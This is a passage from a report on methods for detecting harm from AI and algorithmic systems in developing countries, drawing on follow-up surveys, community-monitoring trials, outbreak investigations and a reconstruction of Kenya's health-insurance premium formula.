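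A larger phone survey would also have missed farmers with no number to call. Only 61 per cent of farmers had a number in the land register. In the comparison areas, 90 per cent of those farmers eventually cashed their cheques, against 72 per cent of those without a number. A perfect survey of everyone with a number would therefore have put the share of unpaid farmers at 10 per cent instead of the actual 17 per cent, and would have missed nearly two-thirds of the unpaid farmers.

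### How many people to follow

If a harm strikes each person independently with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one case among n people is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects a proportion p of users, a study needs to follow about 3/p people. For a harm that affects 1 person in 500, that is about 1,500 people. If none of n people has suffered a harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. For example, a harm that nobody reported among the 4,124 patients in Ghana could still affect up to 1 patient in about 1,400.

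When people don't disclose a harm, a survey finds a lower rate than the true one. If only half of those harmed mention it, a harm that affects 1 in 500 people looks like 1 in 1,000, and the survey needs 3,000 people. One case is also seldom enough to act on. WHO advises that a meaningful assessment usually takes at least three cases, which roughly doubles the sample again. The table gives the number of completed interviews needed for a 95 per cent chance of success.

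| Harm affects | One case, everyone discloses | One case, half disclose | Three cases, half disclose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,260 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,600 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 37,800 |

These are minimum figures, because the formula assumes that each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. If 1,500 users live in 50 villages, and each village relies on one health worker with the same app, a bad habit in one village may harm several families there and none elsewhere. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between people in the same village, 1,500 users provide about as much information as 600 unconnected ones.

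Mistaken reports are also a problem because they can outnumber true ones. If 1 in 100 unharmed people misunderstands the question and says yes, a group of 1,500 would produce about 15 false cases and 3 true ones. Someone therefore has to check each case against a clinic record, a receipt or the patient's own account.

The people who drop out matter for the same reason. Losing only 79 of 4,270 patients is an excellent result, but a harm of 1 in 500 would affect only eight or nine people in that group. If the harm made them unreachable, the researchers could have missed every case.

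### Answers that please the caller

People often tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear. In *Yours Is Better!* (2012), Dell and colleagues showed people in Bangalore two versions of a technology and implied that the interviewer had developed one of them. People tended to prefer the interviewer's version, even when the two were identical. The tendency was stronger when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. Villagers will probably tell a visiting developer that they like its chatbot, even if they don't.

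In Telangana, 93 per cent of farmers told callers they were satisfied with the scheme. That may be true, since most had received a cheque, but it is weak evidence because the callers said they were working for the government that had just handed out the money. The farmers' answers about cashing cheques are more convincing because they concern a fact, and bank records largely confirmed them.

An outside organisation should make the calls, using local speakers who introduce themselves as researchers on health or farming and do not mention the AI system at the start. If anyone asks who is paying, they should answer truthfully. "How many tablets did she take on the first day?" is a better question than "Was the advice helpful?", because politeness is less likely to affect the answer. The callers should also put the same questions to a comparison group of people who don't use the service. If both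 groups play down their problems to the same degree, a difference between them will still show up, though it will look smaller than it is. But if users play down their problems more because they are grateful for a free service, the service will look safer than it is.

### A follow-up study for an AI advice line

Suppose an AI system answers parents' questions about sick children over the phone. The deployer wants to know whether the system's advice leads to wrong doses or late clinic visits.

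The register should list everyone who contacts the line, starting with their first call, including those who hang up or whom the system fails to understand. If the deployer enrolled only people who finished a conversation, it would miss parents who gave up. Each entry needs the date, the language, the system version, the child's age and a safe time to ring. Because many families share phones and one parent may call from several, each entry should also have a second contact and a village, and the register has to identify children as well as phone numbers. A health worker who calls on behalf of a family should ask whether researchers may contact the family directly.

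For comparison, the deployer could send a random half of callers to a nurse. All callers would first answer a few questions about danger signs, so that urgent cases go straight to a clinic and stay out of the comparison. Splitting callers at random is better than comparing callers with non-callers, because parents call when a child is ill, and their children would do worse than others even if the advice were perfect. If there are too few nurses, the deployer could open the line in randomly chosen districts first. It would then have to survey families with sick children in all the districts, and most of those families would never have used the line, which would dilute any effect.

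| When | What the caller asks or records |
|---|---|
| First contact | The child's symptoms, when they began, and any medicine or treatment in the past week |
| Day 3 | What the family did next, which medicine the child took and how much, and whether and when they went to a clinic |
| Day 28 | Whether the child has recovered, any hospital stay or death, and what the illness cost the family |
| End of each interview | Where the family got advice, whether they followed it, and whether anything else happened |

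The questions about advice come last so that they don't influence the earlier answers. The callers should not know which families spoke to the AI system, at least until they reach those questions. If a child is still in danger on day 3, the caller needs to be able to hand the family over to a nurse, even though this will make the line look safer than it would be without the study.

Suppose a harm affects 1 in 500 families and half of the affected families would disclose it when interviewed. A deployer that wants a 95 per cent chance of hearing about at least one case needs 3,000 completed interviews with users of the AI system. If 48 per cent of calls succeed, as in Telangana, it must start with about 6,300 families. The calls in Telangana's monitored areas cost a little under $4 per completed interview, so 3,000 interviews would cost about $11,000, excluding any home visits or interviews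 with the nurse's callers. The deployer may need more interviews to compare the AI system's callers with the nurse's. If 3 per cent of the AI system's callers and 2 per cent of the nurse's have a child admitted to hospital, it needs about 3,800 children in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The deployer also needs a rule for when to stop trying to reach a family. *Predictors of antibiotics co-prescription with antimalarials for patients presenting with fever* describes a Tanzanian cohort in which staff counted patients as lost only after three visits to the house and five phone calls. Visiting every family that doesn't answer would be expensive, but the deployer could visit a random sample, for example one in ten, and count each of their answers ten times.

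The same approach works for families without phones, who may have reached the line on a borrowed handset or through a health worker. In Telangana, visiting a random sample of the farmers without listed numbers and combining the two groups in their true proportions would have given the correct figure of 17 per cent unpaid (0.61 × 10 + 0.39 × 28). If people tell a visitor more than they say on the phone, families without phones will appear to suffer more harm from the advice line than they do. The field workers should also visit some families with phones, to measure how much of the difference comes from the visit itself.

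## Monitoring by communities: what the trials found

In community monitoring, residents check a service against a stated standard and press those responsible to meet it. A follow-up study needs callers and vehicles, and it ends when the money runs out. Residents are there all year, and together they see far more of a clinic or a ration shop than any visiting researcher. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) cites an estimate that the World Bank alone put $85 billion into programmes of this kind in the early 2000s.

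For community monitoring to improve a service, residents have to learn what the service owes them and be able to see whether they get it. They then have to agree that there is a shortfall and press the provider to fix it, and the provider needs the power to do so. Finding harm requires only the steps up to agreement, after which someone can record the shortfall even if the provider does nothing.

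The same programmes can also help without any pressure from residents. Raffler and colleagues point out that village meetings may persuade more sick people to visit the clinic, and that staff may work harder because they have seen their own results.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) made the approach famous. Starting in 2004, local organisations held two rounds of meetings in randomly chosen Ugandan communities. Residents saw how their clinic was performing, drew up plans and met the staff. Each meeting drew only about 150 people, in areas with an average of 2,500 households. A year later, residents were monitoring the clinic more closely and using it more. Care had improved, infants weighed more and fewer young children were dying.

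Ten years later, Raffler and colleagues tested a programme that copied this one as closely as possible. They randomly chose which of 187 health centres in 16 districts would take part. Facilitators gave residents and staff a report card on their centre, with district averages for comparison and pictures for people who couldn't read. About 100 residents came to a typical meeting. Staff met separately, and then the two sides agreed a "social contract" listing what each would do. The facilitators came back every six months to check on progress. Surveyors interviewed 7,288 households before the programme began and again 20 months after the meetings, without knowing which centres were taking part.

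The programme had no measurable effect on how much residents monitored the clinics, how much pressure staff felt, how many people sought care or how many children died. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small effects on most of these outcomes. Quality of care improved by only 0.07 standard deviations, well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. The most tangible gain was in drug supply, as clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. Staff can prevent many shortages by ordering on time and not selling the clinic's stock privately.

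The staff may have been thinking of their superiors rather than their patients. The effect on quality was nearly twice as large where local government health officials came to the meetings, but the officials were not assigned at random and may have chosen the more promising clinics.

Several things may explain why residents applied no extra pressure. Eight months after the meetings, fewer than a fifth of households in the programme's villages had heard of them. Residents had no way to punish a negligent nurse, and they could not tell negligence from a late delivery of supplies. Staff could always blame the ministry, and often they would have been right. An AI system makes this excuse stronger, because a benefits clerk who says the computer decided may be telling the truth and have no power to change the result.

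### Roads in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared monitoring by residents with professional audits in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a road with a grant of around $8,800. After construction, engineers dug holes in the roads to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken used this data to estimate what each road had cost. The missing money was the difference between this estimate and the village's accounts, and it averaged about 24 per cent of reported spending.

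Olken told officials in randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was 4 per cent. This cut the missing share by about eight percentage points. In another random set of villages, which partly overlapped with the first, residents received 300 or 500 invitations per village to the meetings where officials account for the money. The invitations mattered because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited, and the village head normally decides whom to invite. In half of the villages with invitations, residents also received anonymous comment forms.

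Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, and villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting. But the missing share fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

This average combines different results for wages and materials. Invitations cut the missing share of wages by 14 to 22 points but did not reduce missing materials, which made up far more of the cost. A worker whose pay has disappeared has a strong reason to come to the meeting and argue. But a thin layer of gravel harms each resident only slightly, so everyone can leave the complaint to somebody else, which economists call free-riding. Residents monitoring a welfare formula would probably also fight for their own rations but not for the formula's accuracy.

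The comment forms reduced missing money only when local leaders had no part in handing them out. The share of money missing was 5 to 9 percentage points lower where schoolchildren took the forms home, but no lower where neighbourhood heads distributed them. Some of these estimates are too imprecise to rely on alone, but the evidence for a difference between the two distribution methods is stronger. Forms distributed by neighbourhood heads also contained more favourable ratings, even though more money was missing in those villages. The heads had apparently given them to people who would speak well of the project.

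In audited villages, nearly 20 per cent of the money was still unaccounted for, and officials gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. Most of the auditors' findings concerned missing paperwork and would not have proved theft in court. Even so, Olken estimated that each audit produced net benefits of about $245.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the same experiment and reached a more favourable view of participation, finding that it substantially reduced missing money in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. Olken had assigned audits and invitations independently, so the comparison is fair, although they made it after the original results were known. If they are right, residents may monitor less when they expect a professional audit. A ministry that announces an audit of its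 benefits software and sets up village monitoring in the same month may then gain little from the monitoring.

### Shared forests and water

The most consistently encouraging results come from natural resources. Researchers ran coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, introducing community monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities. *EGAP Natural Resource Governance Metaketa Resources*, by Leaver and Lisiecki, describes the trials as tests of whether such monitoring promotes sustainable use of water and forests. *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, by Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, reports that overall, across the six countries, monitoring reduced use of the resource and left residents better informed and more satisfied.

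Residents can often see a felled tree or a falling water level, and some of the people taking too much are their neighbours, who can take less. This makes several of the steps easier than in a clinic, where a patient must judge a nurse's work and the nurse depends on a distant warehouse. The steps are harder still with AI systems, because residents see neither the calculation nor the people who wrote it. The six trials are good evidence that outsiders can get communities to start monitoring, but weaker evidence that monitoring would change a ministry's software.

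### Two readings of the clinic trials

Raffler and colleagues compare their results with those of similar health programmes. The table puts the places with the lowest child mortality first.

| Place and starting year | Deaths under five per 1,000 births | More pressure from residents | More use of clinics | Better care | Fewer child deaths |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
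| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

(The entry for Uttar Pradesh is unclear because Raffler and colleagues credit that programme with reducing child deaths in their text but not in their table.)

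An optimistic interpretation is that these programmes work where conditions are worst. Child mortality in Uganda halved between the two trials, so by 2014 ordinary clinic visits could have prevented fewer deaths. The later trial offers some support for this interpretation, because the programme reduced mortality in the areas where surveyors had recorded child deaths at the start.

A sceptic would point out that five of the trials measured pressure (see the pressure column), and it rose only in the first. The Sierra Leone trial saved lives without increasing pressure, apparently because more people went to the clinic. The sceptic would add that the six places differ in many ways besides child mortality, and that the result for the worst-off Ugandan areas is one of many subgroup comparisons, nearly all of which found no effect.

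Both can accept every figure in the table, but they disagree about whether residents caused the improvement in 2004 and whether poor conditions or chance explains why the later trial went differently. Another large trial in places with high child mortality could help settle this, but few African countries are now as badly off as Uganda was in 2004.

In the larger Ugandan trial, meetings and report cards did not make residents watch the health service more closely. People in the programme's villages were, if anything, less confident that they would find out about a lazy health worker. The sceptic therefore has the better case on this question, which is the one most relevant to AI. The optimist's point about conditions may still apply to a new AI system with large, obvious errors, since residents would have more to find.

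### More reports and fewer deaths

Clinic programmes can make people more willing to report a harm, even if those people don't become inspectors. In *Building Resilient Health Systems*, Christensen, Dube and colleagues (2021) studied two programmes in Sierra Leone, in a trial that started two years before an Ebola epidemic. One programme used community monitoring, and the other gave clinic staff awards for good performance. The trial covered 254 clinics in four districts, according to the project summary by Dube, Haushofer and colleagues. During the epidemic, the programmes increased the reporting of Ebola cases by 62 per cent and significantly reduced deaths from the disease.

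The programmes might have increased reports by making patients readier to come forward, by somehow spreading the disease, or by improving the official search for cases. Christensen and colleagues found that the evidence fitted the first explanation. People living near these clinics had come to think better of the care there, so they were more likely to go when they had symptoms. The fall in deaths also counts against the idea that the programmes spread Ebola, since more cases should have meant more deaths.

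An official who ranked districts by reported cases would have concluded that the programmes had made the epidemic worse. *Twenty years of integrated disease surveillance and response in Sub-Saharan Africa* describes a similar rise in Ivory Coast, where reports of suspected measles and yellow fever increased five- to eightfold after community surveillance began. A deployer that earns the trust of the people its system affects should therefore expect more complaints and should warn its managers and funders in advance.

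It isn't clear how much of this effect depends on community monitoring itself. Christensen and colleagues report that both programmes raised the perceived quality of care, so staff awards may encourage reporting too. Patients also stood to gain treatment by coming forward.

### How many alerts were true

Sierra Leone also tried using community monitoring to detect Ebola directly. *Assessment of Community Event–Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015* (Ratnayake, Crowe and colleagues, 2016) evaluated a network of 7,416 community health monitors in nine of the country's 14 districts. The monitors learned to look for six warning signs, such as several sick or dead people in one household, a sick traveller or an unsafe burial. When they saw one, they telephoned a supervisor, who travelled by motorcycle to investigate and passed on anything that still looked suspicious.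 Monitors were also supposed to ring every week, even if they had nothing to report.

Between February and September 2015 they raised 12,126 alerts. Of the people concerned, 287 met the official definition of a suspected, probable or confirmed case, and laboratory tests confirmed Ebola in 16. Over the same period, all the surveillance systems in those districts together found 53 confirmed cases.

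Two measures describe how well such a network performs. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it finds:

sensitivity = 16 / 53 = 30 per cent

The other is the share of its positive findings that are true, which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = 16 / 287 = 6 per cent

The first figure is probably too high, because the 53 cases leave out any that nobody found. For the second figure, Ratnayake and colleagues counted only the 287 people who met the case definition as positive findings. If every alert counts, only about 1 in 760 was true.

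Even careful monitors can have a low share of true alerts when a harm is rare, because false alarms easily outnumber true ones, as in follow-up surveys. In this case, there was very little Ebola left to find. With ten times as many cases, the same sensitivity and the same 271 people who tested negative, the network would have found 160 cases among 431 suspects, or 37 per cent. Residents who look for a common AI harm, such as wrongly stopped rations, should therefore have a much higher share of true alerts than residents who look for a very rare one.

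False alerts also had some value. Most alerts concerned deaths, and negative tests on the bodies helped to show that the epidemic had ended in a district. Checking the alerts was manageable. From mid-June the network produced about 79 a day, or roughly four a week for each of the 137 supervisors.

The network's main purpose was to find cases that contact tracers, who follow people known to have met a patient, would miss. In one district, there were six such cases over six weeks. Monitors found four of them one to three days after symptoms began, and the other two were found after five and seven days. Six cases are far too few to show that monitors are faster. Monitors also found three clusters of measles, which the network was not designed to detect.

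The warning signs worked poorly. Monitors put 95 per cent of their alerts in the category "other", usually with too little detail for anyone to reclassify them later. *Community Event-Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease in Sierra Leone* reports that training was quick and that full operation began only in June, after the epidemic's peak. A community that wants to monitor an AI system should agree on warning signs and test them before the system goes live.

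The weekly call is the feature most worth copying, because it distinguishes a village where nothing has happened from one where nobody is looking. On average, 82 per cent of monitors reported at least once a week. Reported deaths can also be checked against the World Health Organization's expected rate of about 4.66 a day per 100,000 people. Monitors in Moyamba district reported 3.81 and those in Pujehun 0.64, so Pujehun's monitors were probably missing most deaths, and a lack of Ebola reports from them was weaker evidence that there was no Ebola. A welfare ministry could make the same comparison by counting how many of the refusals in its own records the village monitors had noticed.

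### What residents can see in an AI system

None of these trials involved AI, but Olken's villages are a good guide to what residents notice. In *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, Olken (2009) asked 3,691 villagers how likely they thought corruption was in their road project and compared their answers with the engineers' measurements. The two were only weakly related. Where the missing share was 10 per cent higher, villagers were only 0.8 per cent more likely to think there was any corruption. They could apparently detect inflated prices for materials, but not inflated quantities. Nearly all the theft was in quantities, presumably because officials knew that villagers were less likely to notice it there.

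A villager can compare a price with the price in the next shop, but it takes an engineer to measure the depth of gravel. The table applies this distinction to AI systems. Its last three rows describe real harms that residents would usually miss.

| Harm | What residents would notice | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| A fingerprint check wrongly stops rations | Families they know come home without food | A list of who is entitled |
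| A formula sets an absurd premium | Poor households pay more than richer neighbours | A public scale of charges |
| A chatbot gives dangerous advice | A baby gets an adult dose and falls ill | A dosage chart, or a nurse to ask |
| Premiums are 5 per cent too high for everyone | Nothing | A check of the formula |
| Fingerprint checks fail for 2 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of another | A few failures in each group | Records from many villages |
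| A chatbot does harm once in 500 conversations | Usually nothing | Follow-up of many users |

Meetings can reveal some harms that no household could find alone. If 30 families compared their insurance premium notices at a meeting, they might well see that people with leaking roofs were paying more than the shopkeeper. But if the formula overcharged everyone in the village alike, they would still notice nothing odd.

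A single village has too few families to reveal small differences between groups. If a village has 50 families from each group, the rates in the fifth row mean that one family in the first group and two in the second would fail the check on average. By chance alone, about 39 per cent of such villages would show no difference between the groups, or a difference in the wrong direction. An analyst would need about 1,100 families in each group, or some 23 villages, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference statistically. At that scale, it is easier to check the system's decisions directly. A single village is also too small to reveal rare harms like the one in the last row.

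Residents' suspicions can also be misleading. In Olken's survey, people in ethnically mixed villages reported more corruption, but less money was missing there. Olken suggests that people who distrust their neighbours watch them more closely, which reduces theft. An inspector who visited only the most suspicious villages might therefore miss the worst projects. Residents' reports are better for identifying cases to investigate than for ranking places by corruption.

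This suggests a short list of warning signs, each of which a resident can see without knowing anything about software:

- Two or more entitled families lose the same benefit in the same month.
- A family's charge is above the published maximum for a household like theirs.
- Someone needs medical care after following advice from a phone or an app.
- An official says that the computer refused and can't give a reason.

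### Who does the watching

Community monitoring looks cheap partly because residents do much of the work for little or no pay. The Sierra Leone network cost about $1.3 million to set up and $129,000 a month to run. That is about $17 a month per monitor, which had to cover training, phones, motorcycles and fuel as well as incentives, so monitors cannot have earned much. *People-centred surveillance*, a review of such networks in crises, nonetheless reports that health workers and volunteers there were well motivated. But they were fighting a deadly epidemic that they could expect to end. An insurance formula may need monitoring for as long as it is in use, and monitors' motivation may not last that long. As with intermediaries who file complaints, a small flat fee from an outside funder would be better than payment per alert.

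Local leaders can take over the monitoring process without breaking any rule. Before Olken's experiment, 30 to 50 people typically attended the accountability meetings in villages with about 2,500 adults, and most of those who attended belonged to the village elite. If the elite also choose the monitors for an AI welfare system, they may choose friends whose own benefits arrive on time. Drawing monitors at random from everyone who applied for benefits, including people the system refused, would make this harder.

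Fear also keeps people quiet. Almost 9 per cent of the villagers in Olken's survey did not answer the question about corruption in the road project, and many of them seemed uncomfortable about accusing anyone. In Uganda, residents may worry that the authorities will treat criticism of a clinic as opposition to the government, although Raffler and colleagues found the same lack of effect whether the ruling party was strong or weak. People can also fear their neighbours. Sierra Leone's monitors reported few illnesses and only seven unsafe burials. Ratnayake and colleagues suspect that monitors feared the reaction if they reported someone who turned out not to have Ebola, and that families hid traditional burials.

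Anonymous forms can reduce the risk. In Java, they did not bring more corruption problems to light than invitations alone, but they unexpectedly raised the chance that a meeting would take serious action, such as demanding money back, by 1.5 percentage points. Only 3 per cent of meetings overall took such action. Olken attributes the increase to villagers being more willing to side with a critic once they had learned from the forms that many others agreed.

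The forms worked that way because hundreds of people had received them and everybody used the same road. A form about a stopped ration is harder to keep anonymous, since the shopkeeper may know which family it concerns. Monitors could send these to an office outside the area, which would combine forms from several villages before any local official saw them.

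## Finding harm when people do not know an algorithm was involved

Surveys, complaint lines and village meetings can find harm without anyone mentioning AI, but only if somebody notices that something went wrong. When the people affected can't recognise or explain the harm, investigators can either start from an unusual outcome, such as a cluster of illnesses, and work back to its cause, or check whether a system's decisions were right.

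### Working back from kidney failure in The Gambia

On 26 July 2022, a kidney specialist at The Gambia's only teaching hospital alerted the health ministry to a cluster of young children whose kidneys had failed. The country did not routinely count cases of acute kidney injury, so nobody knew the normal rate, but the specialist thought there were far more cases than usual. By 12 August, hospitals had reported 37 cases, and 30 of the children had died. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*, by Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, describes how the ministry and American epidemiologists looked for the cause.

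The ministry kept asking hospitals about new admissions, and by 29 September it knew of 78 cases and 66 deaths. Investigators read the hospital notes and asked families about medicines, food and flooding. All 26 caregivers in the analysis had given the child a syrup before the child's kidneys failed. Many couldn't remember the medicines' names, but 14 could name at least one manufacturer, and eight of them named the same foreign company. Laboratories then tested 23 samples and found two toxic solvents in four syrups from an Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals. Import records showed that the contaminated syrups had entered the country on 21 June, shortly before the first children fell ill.

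Parents often give syrup to a feverish child, so the interviews alone could not have shown that the syrups were to blame. Investigators also needed to know how many healthy children had taken them. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) compared 63 of the sick children with 258 others from the same villages. Caregivers said that 58.7 per cent of the sick children had taken at least one of the four syrups, against 6.2 per cent of the others. After adjustment for age and other medicines, the odds of kidney injury were 9.7 times as high among children who had taken the syrups (95 per cent confidence interval 4.25 to 23.1).

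About 40 per cent of the sick children had no known exposure to the syrups. Some caregivers may have forgotten or never known what they gave, even though interviewers showed them pictures of the bottles when pictures were available. Other children probably had kidney injury from ordinary causes, and doctors noticed the injury because they were looking for it. Bittaye and colleagues attribute at least 60 per cent of the cases to the syrups. The ministry's experts assessed the cases one by one and attributed 56 of the eventual 82 to the syrups, according to Barrow, Bittaye and colleagues (2026), in *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*.

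The ministry acted before it had this evidence. In September it told the public to stop using paracetamol and promethazine syrups, because doctors had heard that the sick children had taken them. It suspended imports from the manufacturer on 4 October, ten weeks after the alert, and workers went from house to house to collect the syrups.

The investigation depended on one specialist seeing many of the cases. If the 78 children had gone to 20 different clinics, each would have seen about four, and perhaps nobody would have rung the ministry.

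### Records for an inquiry into an algorithm

Suppose instead that health workers were using an app that recommended too much malaria medicine for small children. A hospital might notice the overdoses, but the parents would have no bottle to show and might not know about the app.

In the Gambia, caregivers reported that 37 of the sick children and 16 of the others had taken the syrups. If only one caregiver in ten had known about the exposure, investigators would have counted about 4 and 2, and a few mistaken memories could have created or hidden a difference that small. An inquiry into an algorithm therefore has to use documents to find out who was exposed.

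| What the Gambian investigators used | What an inquiry into an algorithm would need |
|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | Dated counts of the outcome in each district, such as overdoses or stopped rations |
| The name on a bottle | A system identifier on every decision or piece of advice |
| Import records | A log of when and where each version came into use |
| Children in the same villages who stayed healthy | The same records for similar people who were not harmed |
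| Samples of the syrup | A stored copy of each version, with the data it used in each case |

The system identifier can be a short code for the system and its version, stored in the person's file and included in any letter or text message. A health worker could copy it onto the patient's card. Investigators could then compare the codes of harmed and unharmed people without asking anyone what they knew about AI.

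A useful notice would tell affected people that a computer system helped make the decision, list the main facts it used, and give a free phone number for correcting them. Amnesty International recommends that governments publicise how such systems work, the criteria they apply and the ways to appeal, in accessible formats and languages. A family without a car can see at once that "you own a car" is false. A notice helps less when the facts are right but the formula gives them the wrong weight, because the family can't tell how much owning a radio should count.

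Somebody also has to be responsible for sending the notice. In 2020/21 Kenya enrolled 882,291 poor households in a scheme that paid their health insurance premiums. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?* found that many never learned they were covered. It was unclear whether the insurer, the county or the national government should have told them.

A public register would list every automated system that an agency uses on people, with its purpose, developer, versions, dates, districts and a responsible official. A doctor or reporter who noticed a cluster of harm could look up which systems had changed there recently. But the entries have to be understandable. Kenya published its insurance formula in the official gazette in March 2024, but the notice mentioned only "household-specific and individual-specific indicators". Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told The Elephant,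 a Kenyan publication, that it was unintelligible.

The agency may not control the records it needs. According to Citizen Digital's *State sinks Ksh.104.8B into SHA system it neither owns nor controls*, Kenya's Auditor General found that a private consortium owns the insurer's computer system and all its intellectual property. An agency in this position needs a contract that gives it copies of the inputs, the outputs and every version of the system.

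Even with good records, working backwards requires an outcome that stands out and has few likely causes. The Kenyan insurer had 16.81 million principal members in March 2026, according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). About 12.6 million worked in the informal sector and 4.2 million in the formal sector, but only 4.78 million were actively contributing. If all the formal workers were contributing, fewer than 0.6 million informal workers were.

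People may fail to pay because the formula overestimates their income or because they can't afford even the correct premium, so missed payments alone don't show that the premiums were wrong. The Star's *Jua Kali Kenyans paying Sh600 to SHA, double the promised rate* (2025) reports that under the old insurance fund, which charged a flat 500 shillings a month, 80 per cent of those expected to pay could not do so every month. Somebody has to check the premiums to tell whether the formula is at fault.

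### How journalists rebuilt Kenya's insurance formula

In August 2025 Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan newsroom working with Lighthouse Reports, asked the Social Health Authority for the exact formula, the variables and their weights. The authority did not respond until the newsroom complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered it to reply. In November the authority sent a ten-page document with the form of the equation and the 43 variables, but without the weights. It also confirmed that the developers had used data from a 2021 government survey of some 17,000 households.

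The formula is a linear regression, which gives each household trait a weight and adds up the results:

log(predicted spending per person) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Each x is an answer, such as 1 for owning a radio and 0 for not owning one, and each b is a weight. Urban and rural households have separate sets of weights. The premium is 2.75 per cent of the household's estimated income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month.

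The journalists could estimate the missing weights because the survey also recorded what each household consumed. They obtained the survey from the national statistics bureau, separated urban from rural households, and fitted the regression to 80 per cent of each group. They then predicted the spending of the remaining 20 per cent and compared the predictions with the survey's figures. Testing the formula on the same households used to set its weights would have made it look more accurate than it is.

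The rebuilt formula explained 66 per cent of the variation (R²) in spending among urban households and 46 per cent among rural ones. Lighthouse Reports says these figures are similar to those for other countries' formulas and for an academic model that at least one of the system's early researchers helped to write using the same survey.

The formula tended to overestimate the spending of poor households and underestimate that of rich ones. It overestimated spending for 80 per cent of the poorest households and got 16 per cent right, while it underestimated spending for more than 60 per cent of the richest. Its exclusion error, the share of households in the poorest 40 per cent that it wrongly placed above that group, was 39 per cent. For the poorest quarter, the equivalent error was more than half.

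The formula was most likely to misclassify poor households as not poor when they resembled richer ones, such as those with electricity, a head who had finished secondary school or a home in a better-off county. Poor households made up mostly of women were also more likely to be misclassified. One young woman in Meru County worked as a farmhand, usually walked four kilometres to work and ate less than she wanted. The formula estimated her income at nearly twice its real level, partly because she had electricity, wooden walls and a high school education.

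### Why regression overestimates the poorest

Two households might give the same 43 answers even though one spends 4,000 shillings a month per person and the other 8,000. The formula would give both the same estimate, somewhere in between, so the poorer household would pay too much and the richer one too little. The same thing happens across the population, because many of the poorest households are poorer than their roof and toilet suggest.

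The size of the effect depends on R². On average, a regression prediction covers only a fraction R² of the distance between a household's actual value and the mean:

average prediction ≈ mean + R² × (actual value − mean)

If R² were 1, the prediction would equal the actual value. With the rural value of 0.46, a household one standard deviation below the mean gets an estimate only 0.46 standard deviations below it. The table shows these gaps as the typical estimate divided by actual spending, assuming for illustration that the standard deviation of log spending is 0.6.

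| Household's actual spending | Urban (R² = 0.66) | Rural (R² = 0.46) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| One standard deviation below | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| At the mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One standard deviation above | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On these assumptions, a very poor rural household would typically be charged nearly twice the correct premium, unless the 300-shilling minimum applied to both the charged and correct amounts. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, about 86 per cent of rural households one standard deviation below the mean would get an estimate above their true spending. This is close to what the journalists found among the poorest households, so their result probably reflects a general property of the method rather than an error in their reconstruction.

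More informative questions would raise R² and reduce the problem, but there is a limit to what questions about roofs and radios can reveal. The government could also reduce every estimate by the same percentage, but removing the typical overestimate for rural households one standard deviation below the mean would require a 28 per cent cut, which would give better-off households an even larger discount.

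According to Mukami and colleagues, David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the journalists that the government chose to assess wealthy households correctly even if that meant overcharging the poor. The reasoning was that a rich household that pays too little will never admit it, while a poor household that pays too much can appeal.

### Relying on appeals

The government's plan could work only if poor households recognised a wrong premium, knew how to appeal and had their appeals considered. The Star reported in January 2025 that the authority typically did not consider appeals against premiums below 1,000 shillings a month. The average premium at the time was about 600 shillings. According to Nyambura, the authority said in May 2026 that 92 per cent of informal-sector households were assessed at 850 shillings or less. If the same rule still applied, the authority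 would typically not have considered appeals from at least 92 per cent of these households.

Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi, told The Elephant that she avoided registering until a fall left her with a badly broken leg. The system set her premium at 650 shillings a month, and she had to pay a full year's worth, 7,800 shillings, before an operation. Friends raised less than half of that. The hospital sent her home and operated a week later, and she has not been able to afford the aftercare.

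Shortly before the launch in October 2024, the consultancy IDinsight had warned the authority that the system was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey was out of date and contained too few very poor households, so the system was "highly likely" to miscalculate their premiums. IDinsight recommended several changes and a way for people to contest their results, but it estimated that the changes would improve predictions for low-income households by only 7 per cent.

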